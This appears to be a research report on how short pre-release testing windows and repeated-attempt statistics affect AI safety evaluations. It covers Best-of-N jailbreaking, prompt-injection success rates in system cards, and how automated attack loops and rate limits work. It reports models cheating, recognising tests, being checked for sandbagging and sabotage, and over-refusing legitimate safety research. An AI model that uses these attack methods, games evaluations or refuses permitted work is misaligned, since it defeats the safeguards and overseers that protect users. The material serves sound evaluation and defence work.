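During the three weeks, METR used an AI system to review GPT-5's reasoning, according to its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). The review detected many cases of cheating and helped METR determine that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. METR also introduced a checklist of assurances, asking OpenAI for facts that would show whether the test results were misleading. It read through failed runs by hand, as it later did with Codex-Max. METR measured GPT-5's time horizon at 2 hours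 17 minutes, and the model failed at two software projects that would each take a skilled programmer more than 20 hours.

METR also assessed whether GPT-5 might sabotage work inside the company that built it, but left most of this question out of the two-week Codex-Max evaluation. METR said it had found it hard to decide which kinds of sabotage to cover, and that a convincing answer might require much closer work with the developer. Lack of time may also have contributed, though METR did not give it as a reason.

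METR said of its o3 tests, in a statement that TechCrunch quoted, that "we only tested the model with simple agent scaffolds", and it expected that more effort would bring out higher scores. It cautioned that for Claude 3.7 Sonnet "most of the work reported here was conducted in a single week". After 6 days with o1-preview and 12 with o1-mini, METR found that neither model did better than the best public model it had tested, but it "could not confidently upper-bound" what they could do.

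All these limits make a model look less capable than it is. Testers who stop early may not have found the scaffold or instructions that get the best results from it, though the successes they have confirmed still count. In red teaming, too, failing to find a jailbreak in three days is only weak evidence that none exists, even though any jailbreak found in that time is a valid finding.

### Two tests that ran short

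Apollo Research's testing of Claude Opus 4.6 is the clearest case of a lack of time deciding the outcome. Apollo got its first checkpoint twelve days before the release. Preliminary testing found no extreme misbehaviour, but the model often remarked that it might be in a test, so its good behaviour was weak evidence of how it would act elsewhere. Apollo concluded that it could learn little more without substantial new experiments, which would take significant time to develop. It gave no formal assessment and, in a summary it co-wrote for Anthropic, asked readers not to count the testing as evidence for or against the model's alignment.

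If Apollo had published its preliminary results with a warning, a reader skimming for the outcome might still have taken "no egregious misalignment" as a pass.

CAISI, the US government's testing centre, spent at least two or three days of its week with Claude Opus 4.5 on red teaming. According to Anthropic, CAISI assessed whether the model could suggest accurate protocols and new ideas for biological threats. Anthropic does not publish CAISI's findings separately, so outsiders cannot tell whether more days would have changed them. It reports only that red teaming by various third parties showed some increase in risk, though not enough to require further protections.

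Because red teaming takes longer than automated tests, Anthropic red-teamed an earlier snapshot of Opus 4.5 that it had trained not to refuse requests. It then compared the snapshot's automated test scores with those of the released model and judged that the snapshot performed as well.

In a separate two-day test, a biosecurity expert found that Opus 4.5 could generate some credible ideas for enhanced biological threats, which earlier models had not done. Anthropic treated this as a preliminary warning and planned to follow up. For Opus 4.6, it brought in more than a dozen experts, who generally agreed that the model sped up research but did not consistently produce new biological insights.

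Tests that depend on people are hard to shorten. To see how much its models help with a difficult virology protocol, Anthropic gives one group of experts the model and another only the internet. Participants had two days in the Claude Opus 4 trial, four in the Opus 4.5 trial and three in the Opus 4.6 trial. Anthropic's published ratios imply that the internet-only group scored about 0.27 with two days and 0.34 with four, so the extra time alone may have raised the score by about a quarter. People using Opus 4.6 scored lower than those using Opus 4.5, 0.52 against 0.61, and Anthropic suggested that the shorter trial might explain some of the difference. A developer that shortens such a trial to meet a release date will probably underestimate how much its model helps.

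### A model that changes during testing

Developers keep training a model while outsiders test it. Testers who start early have more time, but they may study a version that nobody will use. If they wait for the final version, they may finish too late for the developer to fix what they find.

If METR had waited for OpenAI to confirm the final checkpoint of Codex-Max, it would have started testing on 11 November, three days before it sent its preliminary report. It would also have spent the first day on a checkpoint that OpenAI was about to flag for a bug.

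A tested model can differ a lot from the released one. ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI benchmark of reasoning puzzles, tested a preview of OpenAI's o3 in December 2024. The preview scored 76% with limited compute and 88% with the limits lifted. When OpenAI released o3 the following April, it confirmed that the public model differed from the one ARC Prize had tested.

Other changes between the tested snapshot and the released model are smaller. UK AISI tested an early snapshot of Opus 4.5 for signs that the model would sabotage safety research, and found none. Anthropic then compared the snapshot with the released version. The released model refused harmless requests somewhat less often and more often remarked that it might be in a test, but Anthropic saw no significant change in sabotage. Anthropic expected the institute's tests would have given the same result on the final model.

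A model's willingness to comply seems to change more than its abilities during the last stages of training. Anthropic searched successive snapshots of Opus 4.6 for tests on which a later one did clearly worse than an earlier one. It found only eight out of about 200, so the model rarely seemed to lose abilities. Five of the eight concerned chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and on three of those five the scores fell because later snapshots refused more often. An early snapshot can therefore be a good guide to a model's abilities even if it is a poor guide to what the model will agree to do. Red teams that attack safeguards are studying compliance, so their findings may go out of date sooner than METR's.

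Testers who evaluate an early version of a model can repeat some of their tests on the final version to check whether their findings still apply. The UK institute tested an early snapshot of Opus 4.6 and later found that its results appeared to hold for the released model. Repeating some tests gives stronger evidence than a developer's assurance that the two versions are nearly identical, and it takes less work than a second full evaluation. But testers then need access close to release, when the developer has little time to fix any weakness they confirm.

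Less urgent fixes can wait for the next model. The UK institute found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 often refused to help with legitimate safety research, and Anthropic built a test for this kind of refusal. When the institute ran its own tests on the next release, Opus 4.6, the model refused 26% of the time, compared with 62% for Sonnet 4.5 and 60% for Opus 4.5. A fix for a serious jailbreak could not wait that long, so a developer that learned of one three working days before launch would have to postpone the release, restrict the model or accept the risk.

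### The case for short windows

Developers have reasons to keep testing short. Charnock and colleagues note that longer evaluations take up the time of the employees who oversee them and can interfere with release schedules. But they add that more time lets testers design tests for the particular model and debug, adapt and repeat them.

A tester who has already built good tests needs less of that time. UK AISI had eight days with Opus 4.5 and three working days with Opus 4.6, and it studied much the same question in both models. For Opus 4.5 it used a scaffold it had built on top of Petri, Anthropic's open-source auditing tool. On harmless tasks, models struggled to tell the scaffold's output from records of real use. In its three days with Opus 4.6, UK AISI still compared three models, including their refusal rates above, and found no sabotage. Three days would have been far too few for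 a tester starting from nothing. Apollo needed new experiments for Opus 4.6 and could not finish in the time it had.

But reused tests become less useful as models improve. When asked which of two conversations was a test, Opus 4.6 chose correctly 80% of the time, compared with 72% for Opus 4.5. The institute cautioned that a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. It also said it had tested only a limited number of sabotage scenarios and no other kind of risk.

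Models can also become too good for a test to measure. When OpenAI released GPT-5, it reported that its standard set of forbidden requests no longer gave a useful signal because recent models handled it almost perfectly. Opus 4.6 did so well on most of Anthropic's automated tests of AI research ability that they could no longer help rule out dangerous autonomy, so Anthropic based its judgement mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Running a test may take only an afternoon, but this saves little time if testers then have to develop a new one.

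An evaluation can also cover later models in advance. In its Codex-Max report, METR projected six months ahead from how fast OpenAI's models had been improving, assuming no sudden breakthrough. Its worst case for April 2026 was a time horizon of about 13.5 hours, which it judged too short to pose the dangers it was studying. If such a forecast holds, testers of the next model only need to check that it is on trend, which takes less time than a full assessment.

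The June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol could not show whether this forecast had held. The 11-hour figure is below METR's worst case, the 270-hour figure is far above it, and the model appeared about two months after the date of the forecast. METR also warned that the method would fail if the trend broke sharply, which is the kind of change a safety test most needs to catch.

UK AISI had examined earlier OpenAI models and had tests ready for GPT-6 Astra, but it finished only the short ones before release. Long tests, in which the model works through a task with tools, take more hours to run and produce longer transcripts to read, so experience with earlier models saves less time on them. They are also closer to how people now use these models. Short testing periods are therefore easiest to defend when the model is a modest update and testers are asking a question they have asked before. Astra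 was a much larger step, and the institute had to leave out the tests most likely to show what was new about it.

Reusing a test saves time, but the test can quickly become too easy. In its later hacking tests, AISI ran GPT-5.6 Sol on the same simulated company network as the two Astra models, with the hacking safeguards of all three turned off. The institute can try each new model on this network without designing another. But both Astra models solved the network, which was AISI's hardest to date, so the institute will probably need a harder one to measure the next large improvement.

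## How the chance of a successful attack grows with repeated attempts

Testers with only a few days can still make thousands of attempts, because a script can repeat an attack overnight. The chance that at least one succeeds depends on how often a single attempt works and whether the attacker learns from the failures.

### One request, many attempts

Suppose an attack on one harmful request succeeds with probability *p* each time someone sends it, so a single attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*. If the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't affect the next, the chance that all *k* of them fail is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *k* times. In every other case at least one attempt succeeds, so the chance of a success within *k* attempts is:

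1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

For an attack that works once in a thousand tries (*p* = 0.1%), the chance of at least one success is about 2.5% after 25 attempts, 9.5% after 100, 63% after 1,000 and 95% after about 3,000. A tester who stops after 25 attempts will miss this attack about 39 times out of 40. At first, doubling the number of attempts nearly doubles the chance of success, but the gains shrink as the number of attempts approaches 1/*p*.

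The formula assumes that *p* is the same for every attempt. It overstates the risk if the developer bans the account after 50 blocked requests, and understates it if the attacker uses each refusal to improve the next attempt.

### Best-of-N, December 2024

In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024), the best-known measurement of repeated attempts, Hughes, Price and colleagues took 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark, and altered them at random, for example by scrambling characters or changing capitalization. For each request, they sent each model up to 10,000 altered versions, stopping when an automatic grader judged an answer harmful. People then reviewed the flagged answers. An incomplete answer still counted as a success if it gave the user relevant information.

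The researchers reported the attack success rate at *k* attempts, or ASR@*k*, which is the share of requests that worked at least once within *k* attempts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 0.6% of the requests when asked once in plain wording. With altered versions of the requests, the rate was 41% within 100 attempts and 78% within 10,000. GPT-4o reached 50% within 100 attempts, in a run that cost $9, and 89% within 10,000. Gemini 1.5 Pro reached 50% within 10,000.

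Over 500 attempts, randomly altering requests succeeded on 3.5 to 22 times as many of them as repeating the plain wording did. Plain repetition gained almost nothing when the researchers set the models' temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, to zero. The model then gives nearly the same answer each time, so the attempts are far from independent. An altered request that had worked once produced a harmful answer again only about 20% of the time. By the basic formula, sending it ten more times would give about an 89% chance of at least one more success.

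These success rates describe 2024 models and are a poor guide to current ones. The shape of the curve is more lasting, and it doesn't match the basic formula, which assumes that every request has the same chance of success. Under that formula, a success rate of 41% at 100 attempts would imply about 99.5% at 1,000, but the rate against Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still 78% after 10,000.

### Why the average grows more slowly

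The formula fails here because some requests are much harder to break than others. For example, a list of harmful requests might have four equal groups, where a single attempt succeeds 10%, 1%, 0.1% and 0.01% of the time. The average success rate is about 2.8%. The table compares this list with one where every request has a 2.8% chance.

| Attempts per request | ASR@*k*, four groups | ASR@*k*, equal chances |
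|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| 10 | 18.9% | 24.5% |
| 100 | 43.5% | 94.0% |
| 1,000 | 68.2% | Nearly 100% |
| 10,000 | 90.8% | Nearly 100% |

The easy requests succeed early, so most later attempts go to requests that almost never work. The model appears equally safe on both lists of requests on the first attempt.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, worked out when this produces a power law, the pattern that Hughes and colleagues had found. The power law is:

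−log(ASR@*k*) ≈ *a* × *k*^(−*b*)

Here *a* and *b* are constants that depend on the model and the attack. Once the attack has succeeded on most requests, the left side is close to the share on which it still fails. Every tenfold increase in attempts therefore divides that share by the same factor, 10^*b*, which is about two if *b* is 0.3. The Claude 3.5 Sonnet figures imply a *b* of about 0.28, so another tenfold increase, to 100,000 attempts, would raise the attack's success rate from 78% to roughly 88%.

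Schaeffer and colleagues confirmed that each request on its own follows the basic formula. They then proved that the average over many requests follows a power law with exponent *b* only if, for very small *p*, the density of requests with success chance *p* is roughly proportional to *p*^(*b* − 1). When *b* is below 1, this density rises steeply as *p* approaches zero, so at any budget some requests are still too hard.

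The power law fails when there is no such pile-up of very hard requests. In the Best-of-N study, Llama 3 8B, a small open model, complied with every request within the allowed number of attempts. Without very hard requests to lower the average, its success rate rose faster than any power law.

The result also changes how a tester should forecast the success rate over many attempts. Schaeffer and colleagues estimated how the chance of success varied across requests and calculated the curve from that, instead of fitting a curve to the average success rate. On synthetic data with a known exponent, this cut the relative error about tenfold. A tester using the older method would need 100 to 10,000 times as many attempts to match that accuracy.

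### Predicting a large budget from a small one

Testers rarely have time for 10,000 attempts per request, so they want to predict the success rate of such a long run from a shorter one. Hughes and colleagues fitted their power law to the first 1,000 attempts and predicted the final success rates with an average error of 4.6 percentage points across text, images and audio. Their predictions were consistently too low for the models with the highest final rates.

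A simpler method is to take each request's observed success rate and put it into the basic formula. It goes wrong because it treats a request with no successes in 100 attempts as impossible to break. In Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, the researchers instead assume that the success chances follow a Beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1. This gives a short formula for predicting the rate at *N* attempts from the rate at a smaller number, *n*:

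ASR@*N* ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@*n*) × (*n*/*N*)^α

The exponent α comes from how the successes in the small run are spread across requests. If attacks have succeeded on 40% of requests after 100 attempts each, and α is 0.3, the formula predicts about 70% after 1,000.

Feng and colleagues tested the formula with three kinds of attack, two models and two automatic judges. From 100 attempts per request, they predicted the success rate at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the simpler method. For randomly altered requests against GPT-4.1-mini, the formula predicted 89.4% and the simpler method predicted 77.2%, while the true rate was 92.6%.

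They also found that the ranking of attacks can reverse as the number of attempts grows. Against GPT-4.1-mini, an attack that adds computer-generated text to the request did better on the first attempt, but random alteration had overtaken it by the fifteenth. Researchers choose how many attempts to allow, so a study that allows one attempt and a study that allows 100 can reach different conclusions about which method is more dangerous, even if neither contains an error.

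Researchers still dispute the exact shape of the curve. *Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) argues that it isn't an exact power law, because the exponent rises slowly as attempts increase. If so, a power law fitted to a small run will predict too little success at a large one, which is consistent with the underestimates in the Best-of-N study. In Biroli's statistical model, the difficulty of requests follows a log-normal distribution, which contains fewer extremely hard requests than a true power law needs. The statistical model, fitted to runs of up to 100 variations per request, predicted the results at 10,000. The experiments used open AI models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. Most of the experiments added noise directly to the AI model's numerical representation of the text, which customers of a commercial model can't do. A smaller check with altered characters supported the same statistical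 structure.

Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026) report in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* that success grew slowly with the number of samples without an injected adversarial prompt, but could grow exponentially with one. Biroli suggests that reported switches to exponential growth may come from the test set, since any finite list has a hardest request. In the four-group list above, only the hardest group is left after about 10,000 attempts, and the unbroken share then shrinks exponentially. A longer list with harder requests would delay the switch. The difference matters to defenders because a better attack removes the protection of slow growth only if Halder and colleagues' explanation is right.

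Some requests may have no chance of working under a given attack. In the experiments of *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026), attacks produced some behaviours on nearly every attempt but failed to produce many others in 100 attempts. A Beta distribution could not represent both, so the researchers added a separate group of requests whose chance of success is exactly zero. With that group included, the predicted success rate levels off below 100% however many attempts an attacker makes. But 100 attempts can't distinguish a zero chance from a tiny one, since a request that works once in a thousand tries has about a 90% chance of failing all 100.

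### Rare behaviours among many users

After release, people send a model many different requests, most of them only once. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues tried to predict whether any of, say, 100,000 such requests would produce a harmful answer, based on a test of 1,000 or fewer requests that had produced none.

Researchers had an AI model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances, all asking in some way for instructions. For each query, they measured the elicitation probability, the chance that the query would produce a particular harmful answer. They calculated it from the probabilities the model assigned to each successive token, which let them measure chances far too small to detect by sampling answers.

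The forecast uses only the ten queries with the highest probabilities. The researchers convert each probability *p* into a score, −log(−log *p*), and plot the score against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. For many kinds of data, the extreme end of such a plot is close to a straight line, so the researchers extend the line to predict the highest score in a much larger set of queries.

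Suppose that, among 1,000 test queries, the top 1% work at least once in a million tries and the top 0.1% at least once in 10,000. A tester who sent each query once would almost certainly see no successful attack. Under the straight-line rule, each tenfold increase in queries multiplies −log *p* by the same factor, here two-thirds. The most effective of 10,000 queries should then work about once in 460 tries, and the most effective of 100,000 about once in 60.

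Jones and colleagues compared their forecasts with the real results for 10,000 to 90,000 queries on two Claude models and the base models behind them. Their forecast for the most dangerous query was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time, but the average error was a factor of about 50 because some forecasts of very small probabilities were far off. A simpler method, which fitted a log-normal curve to all the queries, had an average error of a factor of about 250 and underestimated the danger in 72% of cases, compared with 34% for their method.

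They also forecast the chance that at least one of *n* different queries produces the harmful answer when users send each one once. The basic formula still applies, but each query has its own probability, so the chance is 1 minus the product of the chances that each query fails. This chance can be close to 1 even if no single query works often. Forecasts made from 1,000 test queries were off by a factor of about 20 on average.

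A factor of 20 or 50 is too wide for a precise safety margin, but a developer can still use the estimate to judge whether a rare failure is likely to appear on the first day of public use or almost never. The researchers tested the method on at most three orders of magnitude of extrapolation, while popular models handle billions of requests a day. They also assumed that queries after release come from the same distribution as the test queries, and from people who don't adapt to the model's answers. That assumption fails when an attacker studies the model's refusals.

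### What a clean result shows

The basic formula can also be used to interpret a test in which every attack failed. If the true success rate is *p*, the chance of seeing *k* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)^*k*. For 3,000 attempts, this chance falls below 5% when *p* is above about 0.1%. A tester who sees 3,000 failures in a row can therefore say with 95% confidence that the success rate is no higher than about 0.1%. For other large numbers of attempts, the 95% upper limit is about three divided by the number of attempts.

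| Attempts, all failed | Highest success rate at 95% confidence | Successes in a million attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 6,000 | 0.05% | 500 |
| 20,000 | 0.015% | 150 |

The true rate may be far below the limit, or zero, but the test can't show that. For a model with hundreds of millions of users, a million attempts is not many.

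Some reports give a margin of error of zero when every attack failed, which is a statistical mistake. A common method estimates the margin by repeatedly resampling the observed results, and if those are all failures, every resample will be too. For one such case, *Depth, Not Breadth* instead gives an exact upper limit of 3.6% on the attack success rate.

The limit applies only to attempts like the ones in the test, so 3,000 failures by people using well-known tricks put no limit on the success rate of someone using a new one. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about prompt injection, made this point in June about a public challenge in which 6,000 attempts had failed. According to the table, the success rate of further attempts from the same kind of entrant is probably below 0.05%. Willison still would not let a model control anything where an injected instruction could do irreversible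 damage, because a more sophisticated attacker might succeed.

These limits also assume that the model behaves in the test as it does elsewhere. Apollo Research's 20,000 runs of GPT-6 Astra without a false label would give a limit of 0.015% in the table, but that limit would say little about the model's behaviour elsewhere if it behaved well because it recognised a test.

The attempts must also be independent. Suppose a team spreads 3,000 attempts over 100 harmful requests, 30 for each, and none succeeds. The average success rate across all the requests is then below 0.1%, but the 30 failures on any single request show only that its success rate is below about 10%. An attacker who cares about one request would need to know the second figure.

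Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5 have the same difficulty. The company ran attacks written by professional red-teamers against the model in 129 simulated browser environments, with ten attempts in each. With the strongest safeguards on, all 1,290 attempts failed. If the attempts were independent, the results would put the success rate below about 0.23%. But if the ten attempts in each environment tend to succeed or fail together, there are only 129 separate results, and the limit rises to about 2.3%.

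### How much each answer reveals

Attackers who read the model's answers and adjust can do much better than the basic formula predicts. Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, treat an attack as a search for hidden information, such as which wording will get past a refusal. Each answer gives the attacker some number of bits, *I*, about the target. If the attacker is willing to fail with probability ε, the number of queries needed is at least:

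log₂(1/ε) / *I*

The minimum number of queries is therefore inversely proportional to the information in each answer, so if every answer reveals twice as much, the attacker needs half as many. Cutting the chance of failure from 10% to 1% only doubles the number. Kaneko and Baldwin argue that an attacker can come close to this minimum by keeping a running tally of the evidence and stopping once it is strong enough.

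The published proof that an attacker must collect log₂(1/ε) bits of information doesn't strictly work for jailbreaks, because whether an attack succeeds is a yes-or-no fact, which holds at most one bit. The inverse relationship between queries and information has better support, because the researchers measured it on seven models. They tested jailbreaks, attempts to extract the hidden instructions a developer gives a model, and attempts to recover material the model had been made to forget. For attacks that adapted to the model's answers, a plot of queries against information on logarithmic scales had a slope between −0.97 and −1.03 for every model, where −1 means exact inverse proportion.

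Attacks that only paraphrased the request repeatedly, without using the answers, needed far more queries. Extra information did little to help them, and their slopes ranged from −0.32 to 0.26.

Attackers needed about 1,000 queries when they could see only the model's answer, about 100 when they could also see its probabilities for each token, and a few dozen when they could see its full reasoning. These counts depend on an automatic filter that flagged harmful text, an easier standard than developers now use for their strongest models, so the ratios are more useful than the totals.

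One test with 1,000 attempts can therefore be much more informative than another. For example, the private firms and automated programs that attacked GPT-6 Astra got more information from each answer than a member of the public does. Hiding reasoning and giving uninformative refusals slow down attackers, but also outside testers who use the public product.

### Success rates in system cards

Some developers now publish attack success rates for several numbers of attempts. Anthropic has done this most consistently, mainly for prompt injection. In a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, a strong attack got past Claude Opus 4.5 on 4.7% of first attempts, 33.6% of the time within ten attempts and 63% within 100, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. If every target had been equally vulnerable, a 4.7% success rate per attempt would imply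 about 38% within ten attempts and 99% within 100.

The success of attacks on the next model, Opus 4.6, depended heavily on the environment. VentureBeat reported that when the model operated a computer through a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts was 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed.

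Anthropic announced in its system card for Claude Sonnet 5 that it was retiring the older Gray Swan benchmark, because its models had been at or near the maximum score for several releases. The replacement uses 1,130 attacks in 28 new scenarios. It builds on the public competition that Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe, whose organisers included staff from Gray Swan, several AI developers and the US and UK government institutes. The system card for Claude Opus 5 gives these rates:

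| Model | 1 attempt | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% |

A single attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol was more likely to succeed than 15 attempts against Opus 5. Anthropic tested its own models without additional safeguards and the others through their public interfaces, which may have had some, so the setup didn't favour Claude in that respect. But the test used a fixed set of known attacks.

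Anthropic therefore also used Shade, a Gray Swan tool that improves its attacks through practice. Shade trained on 40 coding scenarios against earlier models, then made 200 attempts on Opus 5 in each. It succeeded in 0.56% of attempts but broke 13 of the 40 scenarios at least once. If all the scenarios had been equally vulnerable, it would have broken about 27 at that success rate, so the weaknesses were concentrated in a minority of them. With extra safeguards that inspect incoming material, Shade broke four scenarios.

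Successful attacks were even more concentrated when Opus 5 operated a computer. About 15 of 2,800 attempts succeeded, all in one of the 14 scenarios. Roughly one attempt in 13 worked in that scenario, far above the overall average of 0.54%, while all 200 attempts failed in each of the other 13.

The two measures can move in opposite directions. When Anthropic turned on the extra safeguards for Claude Mythos 5 in the coding test, the share of successful attempts fell slightly, from 0.45% to 0.41%, but the number of broken scenarios rose from 8 to 11. With so few successes, much of that change may be chance.

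Anthropic describes these tests as deliberately generous to the attacker, since real attackers don't know the exact setting and risk detection each time they try again. That argument is reasonable for an attacker who works on one target, but weaker for one who puts a malicious instruction on a public web page, where every AI agent that reads the page is another attempt. If the instruction works on 0.2% of agents and 1,000 of them read the page, it will hijack two on average.

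Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every prompt injection test. Other developers have published less about repetition. A VentureBeat comparison found that OpenAI gave a single prompt injection score for GPT-5.5, without figures for repeated attempts, and that Google published no prompt injection results for its Gemini 3 models. OpenAI has since allowed for repeated attempts in its jailbreak tests of GPT-6 Astra. A single score may come from one attempt or from the average of many. If a model scores 1%, an attacker who tries a few hundred times could succeed on 1% of requests or on nearly all of them.

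## Rate limits, query budgets and compute caps on automated attacks

A model that resists one attack may fail within a few hundred attempts. The number of attempts an attacker gets depends on how many requests the provider accepts, what they cost, and how soon the provider notices. Testers can face the same limits before release, and they have only days to test.

### How an automated attack spends its budget

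Many automated attacks use three models in a loop. An attacker model receives a harmful behaviour to elicit and writes a prompt. The target, the model under test, answers it. A judge model scores the answer and may explain the score. The attacker then reads the earlier prompts, the answers and the judge's comments, and writes a new prompt. The loop stops when the judge records a success or the attacker has used up its query budget, the maximum number of attempts allowed.

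Each attempt therefore takes at least three model calls, but only the call to the target counts towards the provider's limits. Testers can use less compute for the other calls. *ContextualJailbreak* (Rodríguez Béjar, Braghin and colleagues, 2026) uses a small judge to filter out plain refusals, so a large judge scores only answers that might contain something useful. The large judge's scale of 0 to 5 lets the attacker build on attempts that partly worked.

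Safety-trained models usually refuse to act as attackers, so in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) retrained 22 open models to remove their refusals.

OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes training a specialist attacking model against a varied group of defender models, rewarding the attacker for causing failures and the defenders for resisting. The training used as much compute as some of OpenAI's largest runs of post-training, the stage that shapes a model's behaviour after it has learned from text. A query budget does not include this compute, although the training makes each query more effective.

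In a replica of a public prompt injection contest, GPT-Red found a working attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. OpenAI's post doesn't give the number of attempts on either side, so GPT-Red may have tried more often. But it also beat GPT-5.5 at stealing data from a coding agent while using tokens more efficiently, so its training seems to have improved its attempts.

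### How the limits bind

A rate limit is a cap on requests or tokens per minute or per day. Suppose a tester wants to make 10,000 attempts, the budget in the Best-of-N study, at each of 200 harmful behaviours. That comes to 2 million requests. If *R* is the number of requests allowed per minute, *T* the number of tokens allowed per minute and *s* the number of tokens in an average attempt, the time needed in minutes is:

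2,000,000 / min(*R*, *T*/*s*)

The lower of the two caps decides the speed. The table shows the time under several illustrative limits.

| Limit | Average requests per minute | Time for 2 million requests |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 requests a minute | 1,000 | 33 hours |
| 60 requests a minute | 60 | 23 days |
| 500,000 tokens a minute, 500 per attempt | 1,000 | 33 hours |
| 500,000 tokens a minute, 3,000 per attempt | 167 | 8 days |
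| 500,000 tokens a minute, 10,000 per attempt | 50 | 28 days |
| 100,000 requests a day | 69 | 20 days |

At 60 requests a minute, the test would take longer than any testing window stated for a single organisation since o1. In three days, a tester could send about 259,000 requests, or about 1,300 per behaviour. If every attempt failed, the tester could rule out success rates above about 0.23% for each behaviour. Making 10,000 attempts per behaviour, all unsuccessful, would lower that limit to 0.03%.

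A token cap can slow a test even when the request limit is high. Models that reason at length before answering use more tokens per attempt, so the same cap allows fewer attempts on them.

An attack that uses each answer to choose its next attempt has to wait for that answer. If one round takes 20 seconds, 10,000 rounds on one behaviour take 56 hours, whatever the rate limit. The tester can attack all 200 behaviours in parallel, but that produces only 600 requests a minute, so raising the cap from 1,000 to 10,000 requests a minute would save no time. To use the higher cap, the tester would have to run several independent searches on each behaviour, and those searches would make less use of one another's results.

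Stopping at the first success saves a lot of requests on a weak model. The four groups of requests in the previous section have success chances of 10%, 1%, 0.1% and 0.01% per attempt. With 50 behaviours in each group, a tester who stops at the first success on each behaviour needs about 370,000 requests on average instead of 2 million, and about 85% of them go to the hardest group. On a model that resists nearly everything, the tester has to send almost all 2 million, so safer models take longer to test.

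Account bans work like a query budget that the attacker can't see. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and each failed attempt leads the provider to ban the account with probability *d*. The chance that one account succeeds before the provider bans it is:

*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*) × *d*)

With *p* at 0.1% and *d* at 1%, that chance is about 9%, and an account lasts 91 attempts on average. An attacker would need eight accounts for a slightly better than even chance of at least one success, and about 110 accounts to make 10,000 attempts. Monitoring that catches only one failure in a hundred gives substantial protection, as long as new accounts are hard to get. Testers would also lose access after about 91 attempts on average if the same bans applied to them, so a developer that wants a long search has to exempt them.

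Cost is less of a limit for short prompts. The Best-of-N run against GPT-4o cost $9 for at most 15,900 requests, so 2 million at the same price would cost more than $1,100. Longer exchanges cost much more. At an assumed $5 per million tokens, 2 million attempts of 3,000 tokens each would cost $30,000, not including the attacker and the judge.

Testers who attack open models on their own machines face no provider limits, but they can still run out of computing power. Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues estimated that running each attack configuration on their original 278 harmful behaviours would take several days of continuous GPU time. They cut the list to 50, using a program that picked the behaviours most similar to those it left out. The shorter list still covered every category of harm, but each behaviour counts for two percentage points of the final score.

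### Budgets are conventions

Researchers choose how many attempts to allow, because no property of the model determines the number. Some have allowed 10,000 and others 100, 25 or five, and their results depend on that choice.

Panfilov and colleagues ran four attack methods on 50 requests from HarmBench, using more than 600 pairs of attacker and target models. They allowed up to 25 attempts and counted a request as broken if any attempt worked. The shared limit let them compare methods and focus on the capability of the two models, which they measured with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge and reasoning.

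More capable models were better attackers, and their average success rate rose almost linearly with their score. More capable targets were harder to break. Success fell gradually as the target's score approached the strongest attacker's score of about 62%, and rapidly once the target passed it. For a given target, the success rate followed an S-shaped curve determined by the gap between the attacker's and target's scores. Attackers' success rates tracked their scores in subjects such as psychology and philosophy more closely than their scores in science and mathematics, perhaps because many of the attacks rely on persuasion.

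The researchers extended the curve to human red-teamers, representing them with a score of 89.8%. They forecast that people will become steadily less effective as models improve, because human abilities stay roughly fixed. Automated attackers would then become more important, and access to strong ones would be another limit on testers.

A budget of 25 attempts weakens this forecast. An attack that works 1% of the time has a 22% chance of succeeding within 25 attempts but a 63% chance within 100, so an attacker less capable than its target may only need more tries. Capability is also only part of what makes a target hard to break. Four early Llama models resisted attacks far better than their capability scores predicted, which the researchers attribute to heavy safety training.

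*ContextualJailbreak* shows how much a result can change with the budget. Its attacker had up to 100 attempts per behaviour and learned from the judge's scores as it went. The table gives the percentage of the 50 behaviours the attacker elicited within 10, 50 and 100 attempts. A score of 4 means a nearly complete harmful answer, and 5 means a detailed one that a novice could follow.

| Target | Score 4 or 5: 10 attempts | 50 | 100 | Score 5 only: 10 attempts | 50 | 100 |
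|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120B | 40 | 74 | 90 | 28 | 46 | 72 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 76 | 96 | 100 | 48 | 78 | 90 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 96 | 100 | 100 | 36 | 68 | 90 |
| Qwen3 8B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 62 | 88 | 94 |

With 10 attempts, gpt-oss-120B looks much safer than Qwen3 8B, with an attack success rate (ASR) of 40% against 100%. With 100 attempts, the gap shrinks to 10 points. The researchers write these rates as ASR@4 and ASR@5, where the number is the judge's score. In most other work the number is how many attempts were made, so a reader could easily mistake a 90% ASR@4 for success within four tries.

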